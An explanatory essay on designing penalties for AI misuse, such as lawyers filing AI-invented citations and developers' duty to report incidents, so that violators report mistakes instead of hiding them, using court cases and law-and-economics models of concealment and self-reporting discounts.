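# How to Set Penalties for AI Misuse So That People Report Mistakes Instead of Hiding Them

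## What is being punished, and what counts as driving it underground?

The AI misuse that courts and regulators usually deal with is careless, prohibited or undisclosed use of AI, or a breach of a safety duty, by people and organisations that otherwise obey the law. For example, a lawyer files a brief citing cases that an AI tool made up, or the developer of a powerful model fails to tell the authorities about a dangerous incident. Sanctions are the official penalties for such misuse, including fines, orders to pay the other side's legal costs, suspensions, reprimands and sometimes criminal convictions. In the best-known early case, in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin describes the case as a landmark in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

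Penalties for AI misuse encourage people to be careful, but they also carry a known risk that anyone who has already made a mistake will hide it.

In June 2025 an immigration lawyer relied on an invented decision in a student's visa suit in Washington, D.C. The judge ordered her to explain why he should not punish her. She replied that she had used AI, had not verified the case and deeply regretted it. Wilson (2025) reported in *Judge Spares Attorney Sanctions For ChatGPT Use in F-1 Visa Suit* that the judge credited her "candid and contrite" answer and imposed no sanction. He ordered her to tell any other court about the episode if she ever made a similar error.

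The other lawyer was a public defender in California, whose conduct the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California described in *United States v. Hayes*. In December 2024, prosecutors pointed out that they could find neither the case he had cited nor the sentence he had quoted from it. He called this an "inadvertent citation error" and attributed the quotation to a different case, which does not contain it either. At a hearing, the judge gave him five chances to admit that the first case was not real, and he did not admit it. He later conceded that it was not real but wrote that he had never used AI to draft a motion. The judge found that he had misled the court knowingly and in bad faith, but did not decide whether he had used an AI tool. He paid $1,500, and copies of the order went to the bar and to every judge in the district.

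Other lawyers would mostly learn from these two cases that it is wise to own up when a judge asks. The immigration lawyer received a candour discount, which is a reduced penalty for admitting a violation that someone has already noticed. Other lawyers would learn little about self-reporting, in which a lawyer finds the false citation before anyone else does and writes to the judge unprompted. Unfortunately, they would also learn from the immigration lawyer's case that a failure to check may go unpunished if the apology is good enough.

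A third case complicates the lesson. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) concerns motions in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The lawyers withdrew the motions the day after the judge challenged them, and they told him the truth. He called the drafter's honesty a mitigating fact, then fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Anyone who compares only the fines will see that a candid lawyer paid twice as much as an evasive one. The difference makes sense given the number of fake cases (eight against one), but a lawyer who only skims headlines may not learn that.

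### Three settings

Lawyers are the best-documented example of professionals using AI tools, and their errors are unusually easy to catch. A brief goes to an opponent who has a strong incentive to attack it and can search legal databases to check whether the cited cases exist.

Conditions differ for organisations that hold personal data, such as hospitals and retailers. They must by law protect the data and, in many countries, notify a regulator after certain breaches. Outsiders may learn of a breach only when the stolen records turn up somewhere. Regulators were fining such organisations well before generative AI arrived, so there is a longer record of what people do when reporting a mistake may also expose them to punishment.

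A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often define by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Some US states now require these companies to report critical safety incidents, as defined by statute. The logs, the test results and most of the people who can interpret them are inside the company, so the authority depends far more on the violator's own account than does a judge, who can check a lawyer's filing in a legal database. For that reason alone, a penalty that works on lawyers may fail on developers.

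### Three choices that one fine can move

The threat of a penalty affects whether a person uses AI at all, how carefully they use it, and whether they disclose a mistake. A single fine can improve one of these decisions while worsening another.

Suppose a lawyer saves $400 of working time by having an AI tool draft a brief, and checking the citations takes $150 of working time. Let x be the expected penalty for filing unchecked, meaning the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and suppose checking cuts that expected penalty by 90%. Unchecked use is then worth 400 − x to the lawyer, checked use is worth 250 − 0.1x, and not using the tool is worth zero. Checking becomes the best option once x passes about $167, but above $2,500 the lawyer does better not to use the tool at all. For a colleague who saves only $180 by using AI, checking is the best option only when x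 is between about $167 and $300. A penalty that sets x at $400 therefore leads the first lawyer to check the citations and the second to give up a tool they could have used well.

Judges say they do not want to scare lawyers away from AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, accepted that generative AI can help lawyers who use it properly and carefully. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) reports the same stance from a New York appeals court. It is hard to know how many lawyers have given up on AI out of fear, since quietly stopping leaves no court record.

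Avoiding AI does not protect lawyers from fines either. In the Wyoming case, one of the fined lawyers told the judge that she did not use AI in her practice. She had signed a colleague's motion without reading it. Two lawyers in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, issued in June 2026, were in the same position. For people like these, a fine affects only whether they check the work others give them, not their own use of AI.

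Bigger fines, however, can discourage disclosure. A lawyer who has found an error that nobody else has noticed might avoid the fine by staying silent, so a bigger fine gives them more reason to hide the error, unless the penalties for hiding and for reporting are set to cancel that effect.

### The error, the failure to check, and the concealment

Judges often impose one sum for three separate things. The first is the error, meaning the false citation itself. Lawyers made citation errors before AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a checking program that found several in state supreme court briefs filed before language models existed.

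Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mainly addresses the failure to check. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and honest belief is no defence if they have not. In Wyoming, two lawyers who had not drafted the motions paid $1,000 each for failing to make that inquiry. In the Mississippi case, one lawyer stressed that her statements of law were correct even though the cases cited for them were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this, borrowing an Alabama judge's description of such correctness as "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama judge had reasoned that reducing the penalty when the law happened to be right would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to skip the check.

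Concealment means making an effort to lower the chance that anyone finds the violation. It includes falsely denying the violation, destroying records, and taking care never to create them. The California defender's case was decided largely on concealment, so the judge could leave the AI question open. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer's brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements, and she did not mention AI until the court asked her directly. She paid a single $2,500 sanction for all of it. Elrod wrote that the court would likely have imposed less had she been more forthcoming, but not how much less, so other lawyers in her position can't tell how much candor would reduce their sanction.

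Under rules that require disclosure of AI use, silence can be a violation even when every citation is right. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a rule under which a lawyer who signs an AI-assisted filing without the required certification risks sanctions. The *Fletcher* court had considered its own certification rule but decided against it because it thought existing duties of accuracy were enough.

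Distinguishing error from carelessness matters more in some settings than in others. A citation to a fake case is close to proof that nobody checked, since nobody can have read a case that does not exist. A judge who punishes the error is therefore nearly always punishing carelessness too. A data breach or a model's dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness, because either can happen to an organisation that took every sensible precaution. Punishing those errors regardless of care would give careful and careless organisations alike a reason to hide them.

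### How large, how likely, and of what kind

Economists of law enforcement describe a penalty by its severity (how large it is) and its certainty (how likely a violator is to receive it). The x in the example above is severity multiplied by certainty. An expected penalty of $400 can come from a $20,000 fine that one violator in fifty pays or an $800 fine that half of violators pay. In theory the two deter equally, but they may not feel equal to someone who has just discovered a mistake and is deciding whether to mention it.

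A court order, and especially the fine in it, can understate how severely a lawyer was punished. The fines in most of these cases run from $1,000 to $5,000, though a special master (a court-appointed official who handles part of a case) made two law firms in California pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). Much of the punishment takes other forms. The Mississippi judge barred the two drafting lawyers from her court for two years, disqualified their local partners from the case, ordered one drafter to take a course on AI and ethics, and reported all four to their state bars. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge issued only a public reprimand because the lawyer had already suffered professionally. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney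 fees* describes a firm that avoided any sanction by volunteering more than $55,000, so a table of fines would show it as zero.

Even a small fine can hurt a lawyer later. The supervising lawyer in Wyoming paid $1,000 in 2025. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in another case and gave the Wyoming sanction as a reason. A lawyer deciding whether to confess will think about that kind of consequence at least as much as the fine.

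The size of past penalties is on record. *From Hallucinations to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that one New York judge included a chart of sanctions for AI errors in a ruling. Nobody could make a similar chart of how likely an error is to be punished. The California special master admitted that he had found the fake authorities persuasive and almost put them into an order. Illinois Courts notes that two federal judges had to withdraw their own rulings after staff used AI tools that fabricated citations. If false citations can get that far, others have presumably gone undetected.

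### What hiding would look like in the records

A penalty drives misuse underground when it raises the share of violations that no outsider finds, even if the total number falls. A stiff fine might cut false citations by a third but leave a larger share of the rest undiscovered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm early discovery prevents.

Official counts cannot show whether higher penalties have reduced violations or driven them underground. Let V be the number of violations that occur in a year, and q the share that somebody finds and an authority records. The official count is R = V × q. Suppose 1,000 violations occur and a fifth are recorded, so R is 200. Penalties then rise, and the next year R is 100. People may have halved their violations (500 × 0.2), or they may have committed just as many while the recorded share halved (1,000 × 0.1). More careful record-keeping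 will not settle which happened, because the cases that would distinguish the two explanations are missing from the record.

Charlotin acknowledges this limit. His database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out what he calls the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. It held 206 cases in July 2025, when he told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455, and by 10 October 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The *Fletcher* court cited an earlier count from the database when it said the problem was getting worse. It probably is, but opponents and judges have also learned to look for fake citations, so q has very likely risen along with V, and the count alone cannot show by how much.

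The Mississippi case shows the kind of errors that can go unrecorded. The judge had found two invented cases in one of the plaintiff's briefs. The plaintiff's local lawyer then checked every citation her side had filed since the case reached that court. She reported further misstatements of law, a fake quotation, and a second appearance of one of the invented cases, all in filings that the judge had not flagged. The drafter accepted responsibility for those as well. The judge took the admission as proof of a pattern and cited that pattern as one reason not to reduce the drafter's sanction. The audit was clearly the right thing to do, but the order might discourage other lawyers from auditing their old filings.

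Better evidence has to come from outside the enforcement system, most directly from an audit of filings chosen without regard to whether anyone complained. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a similar audit in academic publishing, which covered 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and found 295 with invented references. The share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. A court could estimate V directly and compare it with R by running this kind of audit before and after a change in penalties.

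Audits can also be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which put the rate of fabricated references in AI survey papers at 17%. The rate was about 0.14% when measured from the papers' source files. The original method of extracting and classifying citations had produced nearly all of the apparent fabrication.

Other signs are indirect. Self-reports might become rare while opponents keep finding errors at the same rate. Mistakes might take longer to discover, or more violators might have kept no record of what they asked the tool. Innocent causes can produce the same patterns. For example, Elrod observed that the problem now often involves false quotations attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that do not exist. This is probably because the models improved and their mistakes became subtler, though it could be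 mistaken for lawyers getting better at hiding errors.

An auditor can pull briefs at random from a public docket, but no outsider can draw a random sample of a frontier developer's internal incidents. For the companies with the most dangerous systems, there may therefore be no independent estimate of V, only what they choose to report and what leaks.

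## When does a heavier penalty produce more hiding?

Economists have worked out when a violator would gain by hiding a violation, although nobody can count hidden violations directly. Their work builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968.

Becker assumed that offenders choose much as everyone else does. They commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than spending the time on something else, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the fine, p the chance of conviction and U(x) the value the person puts on a sum of money x, the offence is worth pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) to them. For someone indifferent to risk, who treats a 10% chance of losing $1,000 as a certain loss of $100, this simplifies to Y − pf.

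To such a person, a rare large fine and a frequent small one are equivalent if they cost the same on average. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) explain in their survey *Public Enforcement of Law* why the state would then prefer the rare one. Catching fewer offenders saves money, and a larger fine costs the public nothing because it only moves money from the offender to the treasury. The state can keep raising the fine and catching fewer offenders until the fine takes everything the offender owns. The cheapest policy therefore seems to be a very large fine that is rarely imposed.

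Becker saw reasons not to combine a very high fine with a tiny chance of conviction. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. People who like risk also respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionately higher fine, so a tiny chance would do little to stop them. Polinsky and Shavell add that a rare, enormous fine harms cautious people by making them bear a heavy risk. All of this assumes that only the state, and not the offender, can change the chance of conviction.

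### The option to hide

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can spend money to lower their chance of being fined. In an example from *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine. If the fine doubles, the same cut is worth $2,000, so offenders will go to more trouble to get it. Sanchirico notes that Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, had already argued that savage punishments drive people to commit further crimes to escape the penalty for the first.

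A lawyer who notices that she has cited an invented case in a court filing, and decides not to tell the judge, still has two options. (How much telling should reduce her penalty is a separate problem.) She can leave the error open, saying nothing but destroying nothing, or she can hide it by deleting her chat logs and preparing a story about a typing mistake.

Let p be the chance that the court finds the violation and penalises her if she leaves it open, and q the chance if she hides it. (This q is one violator's own risk, no longer the recorded share of all violations.) Let F be the penalty and c the cost of hiding. Leaving the error open costs her pF on average, and hiding it costs c + qF. She hides when

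(p − q)F > c.

The left side is what hiding saves her in expected penalties. Dividing both sides by p − q gives the penalty at which she switches to hiding, c/(p − q). With p at 30%, q at 10% and c at $1,500, that is $7,500.

| Penalty | Average cost if left open | Average cost if hidden | Cheaper for her | Chance the court finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | leave open | 30% |
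| $7,500 | $2,250 | $2,250 | no difference | 30% or 10% |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 | hide | 10% |
| $15,000 | $4,500 | $3,000 | hide | 10% |

If a court doubled the penalty from $5,000 to $10,000, the average cost of a violation to the lawyer would rise from $1,500 to $2,500 rather than $3,000, because lawyers would find it cheaper to hide the error. Each lawyer would spend $1,500 on deleting files and rehearsing stories, which Sanchirico counts as pure waste. The court would find only 10 of every 100 lawyers who made the same error, down from 30, and would collect an average of $1,000 per violation, down from $1,500.

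F includes the fine, bar complaints and lost work, so it could easily exceed $7,500 even when the fine is $2,500. Courts may therefore be encouraging hiding even when their fines look too small to do so.

Hiding also takes time that the violator could have spent fixing the problem. Sanchirico's example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. According to a US government brief to the Supreme Court, the firm told its Enron team to make its document policy a priority even though the team was already short of time to deal with Enron's accounting problems. Staff deleted electronic files at three or more times the usual rate. (The court overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.) An AI developer that spent the first day after an incident hiding evidence would likewise have one less day to fix the model.

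### When hiding costs almost nothing

The cost of hiding matters as much as the fine. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of about $167 was enough to make a lawyer check the citations. If an unchecked draft always contains an invented case, and the lawyer has a 30% chance of being fined for it, a fine of about $560 produces that expected penalty. Any fine between $560 and $7,500 then encourages her to check the citations without tempting her to hide the errors she misses.

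If hiding instead costs only $100, it is worthwhile for her at any fine above $500, so every fine large enough to make her check also makes her hide the errors she misses.

Hiding can be that easy when it means never making a record. Sanchirico collects examples from before AI. Lawyers routinely told clients not to put things in writing. Union Pacific, a railway facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, instructed its investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". People who work without records forget what they agreed and repeat old mistakes, but those problems come later. With AI, a lawyer can use a chat window that saves no history, and a developer can decide not to run a test whose result it might have to report.

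*(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* observes that, for practical or constitutional reasons, the law cannot penalize some ways of escaping punishment, such as never creating the evidence. Deterring the other ways does not necessarily reduce hiding overall or deter the original violation.

### Catching more errors can backfire

Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think a higher chance of conviction deters better than a heavier punishment. But a higher chance of detection can encourage hiding, depending on which violations the authority gets better at finding.

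Suppose the fine is $6,000. At the original chances, leaving the error open costs $1,800 on average and hiding it costs $2,100, so the lawyer leaves it open. The court then buys software that raises its chance of finding open errors from 30% to 40%, but not its chance of finding hidden ones. Leaving the error open now costs $2,400, so she hides it. If the court had instead raised its chance of finding hidden errors from 10% to 20%, hiding would have cost $2,700, and she would have left her errors open at any fine up to $15,000. Raising both chances by ten points would not change the fine at which she starts hiding errors, which would stay at $7,500.

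Once hiding is the better choice, finding more open errors adds no deterrence. Under a $10,000 fine, a hidden violation costs $2,500 no matter how good the court gets at spotting open ones.

Sanchirico therefore prefers procedures that make hiding less effective to heavier penalties for hiding. For example, he suggests encouraging employees to keep their own copies of documents, which they can later trade for leniency, so that shredding the official copy achieves less. A log that an AI vendor keeps and the user cannot delete would work similarly. He warns that simply making it harder to escape detection can fail, because violators may try harder to hide.

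Hiding lowers the chance of a penalty much more in some settings than in others. An opponent with a legal database will probably find an invented case whatever the lawyer does to her chat logs. If her chance of a penalty is 60% when she leaves the error open and 55% when she hides it, and hiding costs the same $1,500, then hiding becomes cheaper once the penalty exceeds $30,000. A developer whose own logs hold most of the evidence might cut the chance from 30% to almost nothing by deleting them, and hiding would then become cheaper at about $5,000.

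Becker's trade of fewer inspections for larger fines can also lead people to hide violations. In the earlier example, the fine is $5,000, and the chance of being fined is 30% for an open violation and 10% for a hidden one. If budget cuts take ten points off both chances, the fine has to rise to $7,500 to keep the average cost of an open violation at $1,500. Hiding then saves the lawyer $1,500 on average instead of $1,000, which puts the lawyer on the verge of hiding. If the cuts had instead halved both chances and the fine had doubled, (p − q)F would have stayed at $1,000 and the temptation to hide would not have changed. Sanchirico reads Malik as assuming that state policy does not change how far a given effort at hiding lowers the chance of being fined, which corresponds to taking ten points off both chances.

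Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that the maximum fine is still efficient, as Becker concluded, if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. Even then, a tougher policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crime.

### How a higher fine can lead to more violations

In the lawyer's example, a higher fine always makes a violation more expensive, even if by less than the court intended. Nussim and Tabbach's *Deterrence and avoidance* (2009) showed that when offenders can hide, more punishment or enforcement may increase crime. This can happen when one effort at hiding covers several violations.

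Suppose a lawyer has two chances to file unchecked work this month, one worth $4,000 to her and the other $900. Deleting her logs costs $1,500 and covers both. The chances of detection are still 30% and 10% for each violation.

With a $5,000 fine, she does best to take only the $4,000 opportunity and not hide it, which nets her $2,500. Taking both opportunities and hiding them would net $2,400. With an $8,000 fine, the first option nets $1,600 and the second nets $1,800, so the higher fine leads her to commit two violations instead of one. Once she has paid to hide the larger violation, the smaller one adds an average penalty of only $800, and it is worth $900 to her.

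The example works only for a narrow range of numbers, and a large enough fine would stop her altogether. It is unknown how often real violators are in this position. It is most likely where concealment is a habit, such as a firm-wide practice of keeping no AI logs, because the burden of the habit is about the same however many mistakes it hides.

Violators can also choose violations that are harder to detect. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that many taxpayers who face the same penalty for every kind of evasion pick the kind that is hardest to find. A flat fine for all false citations could have a similar but milder effect. A lawyer with one hour to review her citations would have good reason to use it checking that the cases exist, because opponents find fake cases first, and to skip the slower job of confirming that the real cases support her argument.

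### When the cover-up is free

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), the economist George Stigler gave another reason not to set every penalty at the maximum. He observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. People who have already risked the heaviest penalty have nothing further to lose by doing something worse. Marginal deterrence, the extra deterrence against the worse act, exists only if that act carries a larger expected penalty.

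Covering up AI misuse is often worse than the misuse itself. Suppose a court disbarred every lawyer who filed even one invented case, and a career is worth $500,000. At the chances used above, a lawyer who had already filed one could expect to save $100,000 by hiding it. If the court then caught her lying, it would have no heavier penalty to impose.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that leaving room for heavier penalties for worse violations may require setting penalties for minor ones too low to deter them. An extra penalty for concealment restores some of the difference in penalties, but it can also backfire. Tabbach and Nussim (2011), in *Controlling Avoidance*, found that punishing people for hiding may lead to more hiding and more crime, whereas regulating the means of hiding in advance reduces both. Sanchirico's explanation is that someone who faces a penalty for a cover-up has a reason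 to hide that too.

A violator's limited wealth can have the same effect as a maximum penalty. If a sole practitioner can pay only $6,000, a $10,000 fine takes only $6,000 from her, and a further fine for lying about the error would take nothing more. The court would have to use suspension or another nonmonetary penalty instead.

Punishing the careless act instead of the harm it causes allows smaller penalties. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A penalty that applies only after a spill has to be $10 million to deter properly, while a penalty for using the tank has to be only $1 million. If the chances of detection are the same, the smaller penalty also cuts the gain from hiding to a tenth. But someone has to notice the careless act, and an unchecked brief with no errors looks the same as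 a checked one.

Authorities also punish people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a regulator investigates 30% of incidents and wrongly blames a fifth of the careful organisations it investigates. With a $10,000 fine, a careful organisation that has an incident expects to lose $600 and a careless one $3,000, so being careless costs only $2,400 more. Stigler similarly argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime by narrowing the difference between obeying the law and breaking it. The expected $600 loss also gives the careful organisation some reason to keep poor records. The total effect could be large because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, people who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it. They also expect some people to take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

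### People who do not do the sums

Hardly anyone who files a fake citation has first compared a $2,500 penalty with a $3,000 one. Sanchirico acknowledges critics who doubt that potential offenders know the law, judge their chances correctly or decide rationally, and his footnotes cite an article by Robinson and Darley that raises all three doubts.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Deterrence works for criminals* (Khadjavi, 2018) reports an experiment in a German prison that compared inmates with students. Some participants could steal freely and others risked punishment. Deterrence worked on both the inmates and the students, although Khadjavi notes that surveys in prisons suggest most criminals are biased and may not respond to the threat of punishment.

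Unlike a thief, though, a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations has usually not decided to break a rule. Becker argued that people who act on impulse should be punished less because they respond less to penalties.

Unlike carelessness, hiding comes after a person has noticed the mistake, when they may have days to think about the consequences. A heavier penalty may therefore do little to make a careless person check their work but make them much more likely to hide an error once they find it. Nobody seems to have measured the two responses side by side. If the difference is real, the simple model makes heavy fines for carelessness look better than they are.

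People who do weigh the risk act on their own estimates of the chances of being caught. Suppose the lawyer thinks the court has a 10% chance of finding an open error and a 5% chance of finding a hidden one. She will not hide it even under a $10,000 fine, because hiding would save her only $500 on average. The fine also gives her little reason to check for errors, since she thinks the court is unlikely to find them. A frightened colleague who believes the chances are 80% and 30% will hide the error at any fine above $3,000.

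Larger fines magnify the effect of misjudging the chance of detection, as Bebchuk and Kaplow showed in work that Sanchirico cites. An error of ten percentage points changes the expected penalty by $500 when the fine is $5,000, and by $1,000 when it is $10,000.

Some people hide things without weighing the consequences. Michel, writing about tax cases in a book that Sanchirico quotes, observed that people under investigation often panic and tamper with the evidence. A penalty below $7,500 would not stop them, because they are not making that comparison. Others will not hide an error however large the penalty. The local lawyer who audited her own side's filings in Mississippi would have an extremely high c in the model, and a large fine would probably not have changed what she did.

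## How much less should someone pay who reports their own mistake?

A lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief she has already filed will compare the penalty for telling the judge with the average penalty for saying nothing, which takes into account the chance that no one finds out. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes setting the penalty for reporting equal to that average or slightly below it.

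Leave aside, for now, that she could hide the error. If the full penalty F is $10,000 and the court has a 30% chance of finding the error, silence costs her $3,000 on average. Call the reported penalty f. She does at least as well by reporting whenever

f ≤ pF,

so a court that sets f at $2,999 will hear from her. It gives up almost no deterrence. Filing an unchecked brief with an invented case in it used to cost $3,000 on average and now costs $2,999, so nearly the same lawyers will risk it.

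Self-reporting does leave the court with less checking to do. Suppose it receives 1,000 briefs, 100 of them contain an invented case, and its staff check a random 30% at $200 each. Without self-reporting, they check 300 briefs, catch 30 lawyers and collect $300,000. If f is about $3,000, all 100 lawyers report and the court still collects about $300,000, but staff check only 270 of the other 900 briefs, which saves $6,000. The saving is small because most briefs are clean and staff must keep checking 30% of them, or nobody would have a reason to report. Processing the reports could even cancel the saving. If each penalty costs $100 to collect, the extra 70 would cost $7,000.

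The savings are larger when an authority already knows that something went wrong and is spending money to find out who did it, because a confession ends the search.

Self-reporting also removes risk. The lawyer pays about $3,000 for certain instead of facing a 30% chance of losing $10,000. If she dislikes risk, she might be willing to pay $3,500 to avoid it, so the court could set f a little higher and she would still report.

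Malik independently reached a similar result in 1993, in a paper on pollution that varies by chance. In that model, reporting is compulsory, and the regulator treats a failure to report as a violation.

Innes later added two more benefits. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), violators who report clean up the damage without waiting to be caught, while those who keep quiet clean it up only when an authority catches them. An invented case does its damage when a judge relies on it, so an early correction does more good than a late one. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) added that people who report do not waste money on hiding, so the government can sometimes deter violations with less enforcement.

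### The discount when people can hide

The option to hide makes silence cheaper, so the reported penalty has to be lower too. With the earlier figures (c = $1,500 and q = 10%), a hidden error costs the lawyer $2,500 on average, against $3,000 for one she leaves open. She compares f with the cheaper of the two:

f < min(pF, c + qF) = $2,500.

The penalty for a reported mistake must therefore be less than a quarter of the full penalty. If a court took only a third off, the penalty would still be $6,667, and a lawyer who compared the expected penalties would hide the error.

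If the court sets f at $2,400, the lawyer saves $100 by reporting. The court receives $2,400 per error instead of an average of $1,000, and it learns of all the errors that lawyers notice instead of one in ten. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to get people to report, even where the chance of punishment was well below 100%.

A concealment premium, written G, is an extra penalty for having hidden the violation. It raises the cost of hiding to c + q(F + G), which reaches $3,000 when G is $5,000. Hiding is then no cheaper than leaving the error open, and f can rise to just under $3,000. A larger premium does not raise that ceiling, because the lawyer can still stay silent without destroying anything. Doubling the chance of finding hidden errors has the same effect as a $10,000 premium.

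| Scheme, with a full penalty of $10,000 | Error left open | Error hidden | Reported penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Premium of $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Premium of $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| No premium, hidden errors found 20% of the time | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| No premium, hiding costs only $100 | $3,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |

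Kaplow and Shavell's model supports a heavy premium. The best scheme in the model imposes the heaviest possible penalty on anyone who lies and no further penalty on anyone who tells the truth. The heavy penalty does society no harm because everyone reports and nobody receives it. But if the authority sometimes finds innocent people guilty, they are the only ones who receive the heavy penalty, since everyone who is guilty has already come forward. Real schemes would be less perverse, but some of the people charged the premium would still have had nothing to report.

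A premium also has less effect than its size suggests. The court finds only one hidden error in ten, so each extra $1,000 adds $100 to the average cost of hiding. Tabbach and Nussim found that punishing people for hiding can even lead to more hiding. Finding hidden errors more often is probably safer than raising the premium. At a $10,000 penalty, raising the chance of finding one by a percentage point also adds $100.

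If hiding a mistake costs only $100, the extra penalty for hiding would have to be $19,000 to make hiding as expensive as staying silent. If someone hides a mistake by never making a record of it, the law may not be able to impose any extra penalty, and the penalty for a reported mistake would have to stay below $1,100.

Violators also differ in how likely they are to be caught. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) finds that the best scheme gets only those with a high enough risk of being caught to report. If one lawyer faces a 60% chance of a $10,000 penalty whatever she does, she will report when the reduced penalty, f, is below $6,000. Another lawyer, who can cut her chance to 5% by spending $1,500, will report only if f is below $2,000. A published f of $2,400 therefore attracts only the first lawyer,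 whom the court would probably have caught anyway.

### Reports that do not pay

Some people report their mistakes even when staying silent would cost them less on average. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes an experiment at the University of Queensland with 115 participants, most of them undergraduates. Each participant chose how much to spend on preventing accidents in an imaginary business. Over 20 rounds, those who had an accident could report it and pay a fixed fine, or stay silent and risk an inspection and a different fine. The experimenters set the fine for reporting above the average cost of silence.

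Participants who could choose whether to file a report disclosed 10% of accidents. Those who had to file a statement every round, and so had to write "I did not have an accident" to hide one, disclosed 20%. About half of all participants never reported an accident, and only 4% always did.

In the experiment, few people reported out of honesty alone, although some were reluctant to tell an outright lie. A court could use that reluctance by requiring lawyers to state whether they have found errors in their earlier filings. The experiment did not include a fine low enough to make reporting the cheaper choice, so it cannot show how many more people would have reported with a discount that large. Friesen and Gangadharan note that any discount large enough to be a clear incentive makes accidents slightly cheaper, which may lead to slightly more of them.

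### Admitting it only after someone asks

Kaplow and Shavell's discount shrinks as the chance of detection grows. Someone who confesses should get a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have plenty. If an opponent has already told the judge that a case the lawyer cited does not exist, the lawyer's chance of a penalty may be 95%, and the matching discount is only 5%.

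A generous candour discount can discourage self-reporting. Suppose a lawyer who apologises when the judge challenges her pays $5,000, half the full penalty. If she has a 30% chance of being caught, staying silent costs her $1,500 on average, so the penalty for reporting, f, has to be below that. If she would pay nothing after apologising, as in the case of the immigration lawyer in Washington, staying silent costs her nothing. Any penalty for reporting would then make reporting cost more than silence, and even full forgiveness would only make them equal.

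Judges have a reason to reward lawyers who admit a mistake only when questioned, since those lawyers could still lie. But the court could instead penalise lying more heavily, which would discourage it without reducing the penalty for waiting to admit the mistake.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

People can't report errors they don't know about, so the discount for reporting has to be large enough to make them look for errors too.

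Suppose a lawyer remembers an old brief that she never checked and thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains an invented case. If she ignores it, she expects to lose $1,500, half of $3,000. Checking takes $150 worth of her time, and there is a 50% chance that she will then have to report an error and pay f. Checking is worthwhile if f is below $2,700, so any f under the $2,500 ceiling is low enough. If she thinks the chance of an error is 10%, f has to be below $1,500. At 5%, she has no financial reason to check even if f is zero, because ignoring the brief and checking it both cost $150 on average. In general, f must be below pF − i/e, where pF is $3,000 in this example, i is the cost of checking, and e is the chance of finding an error.

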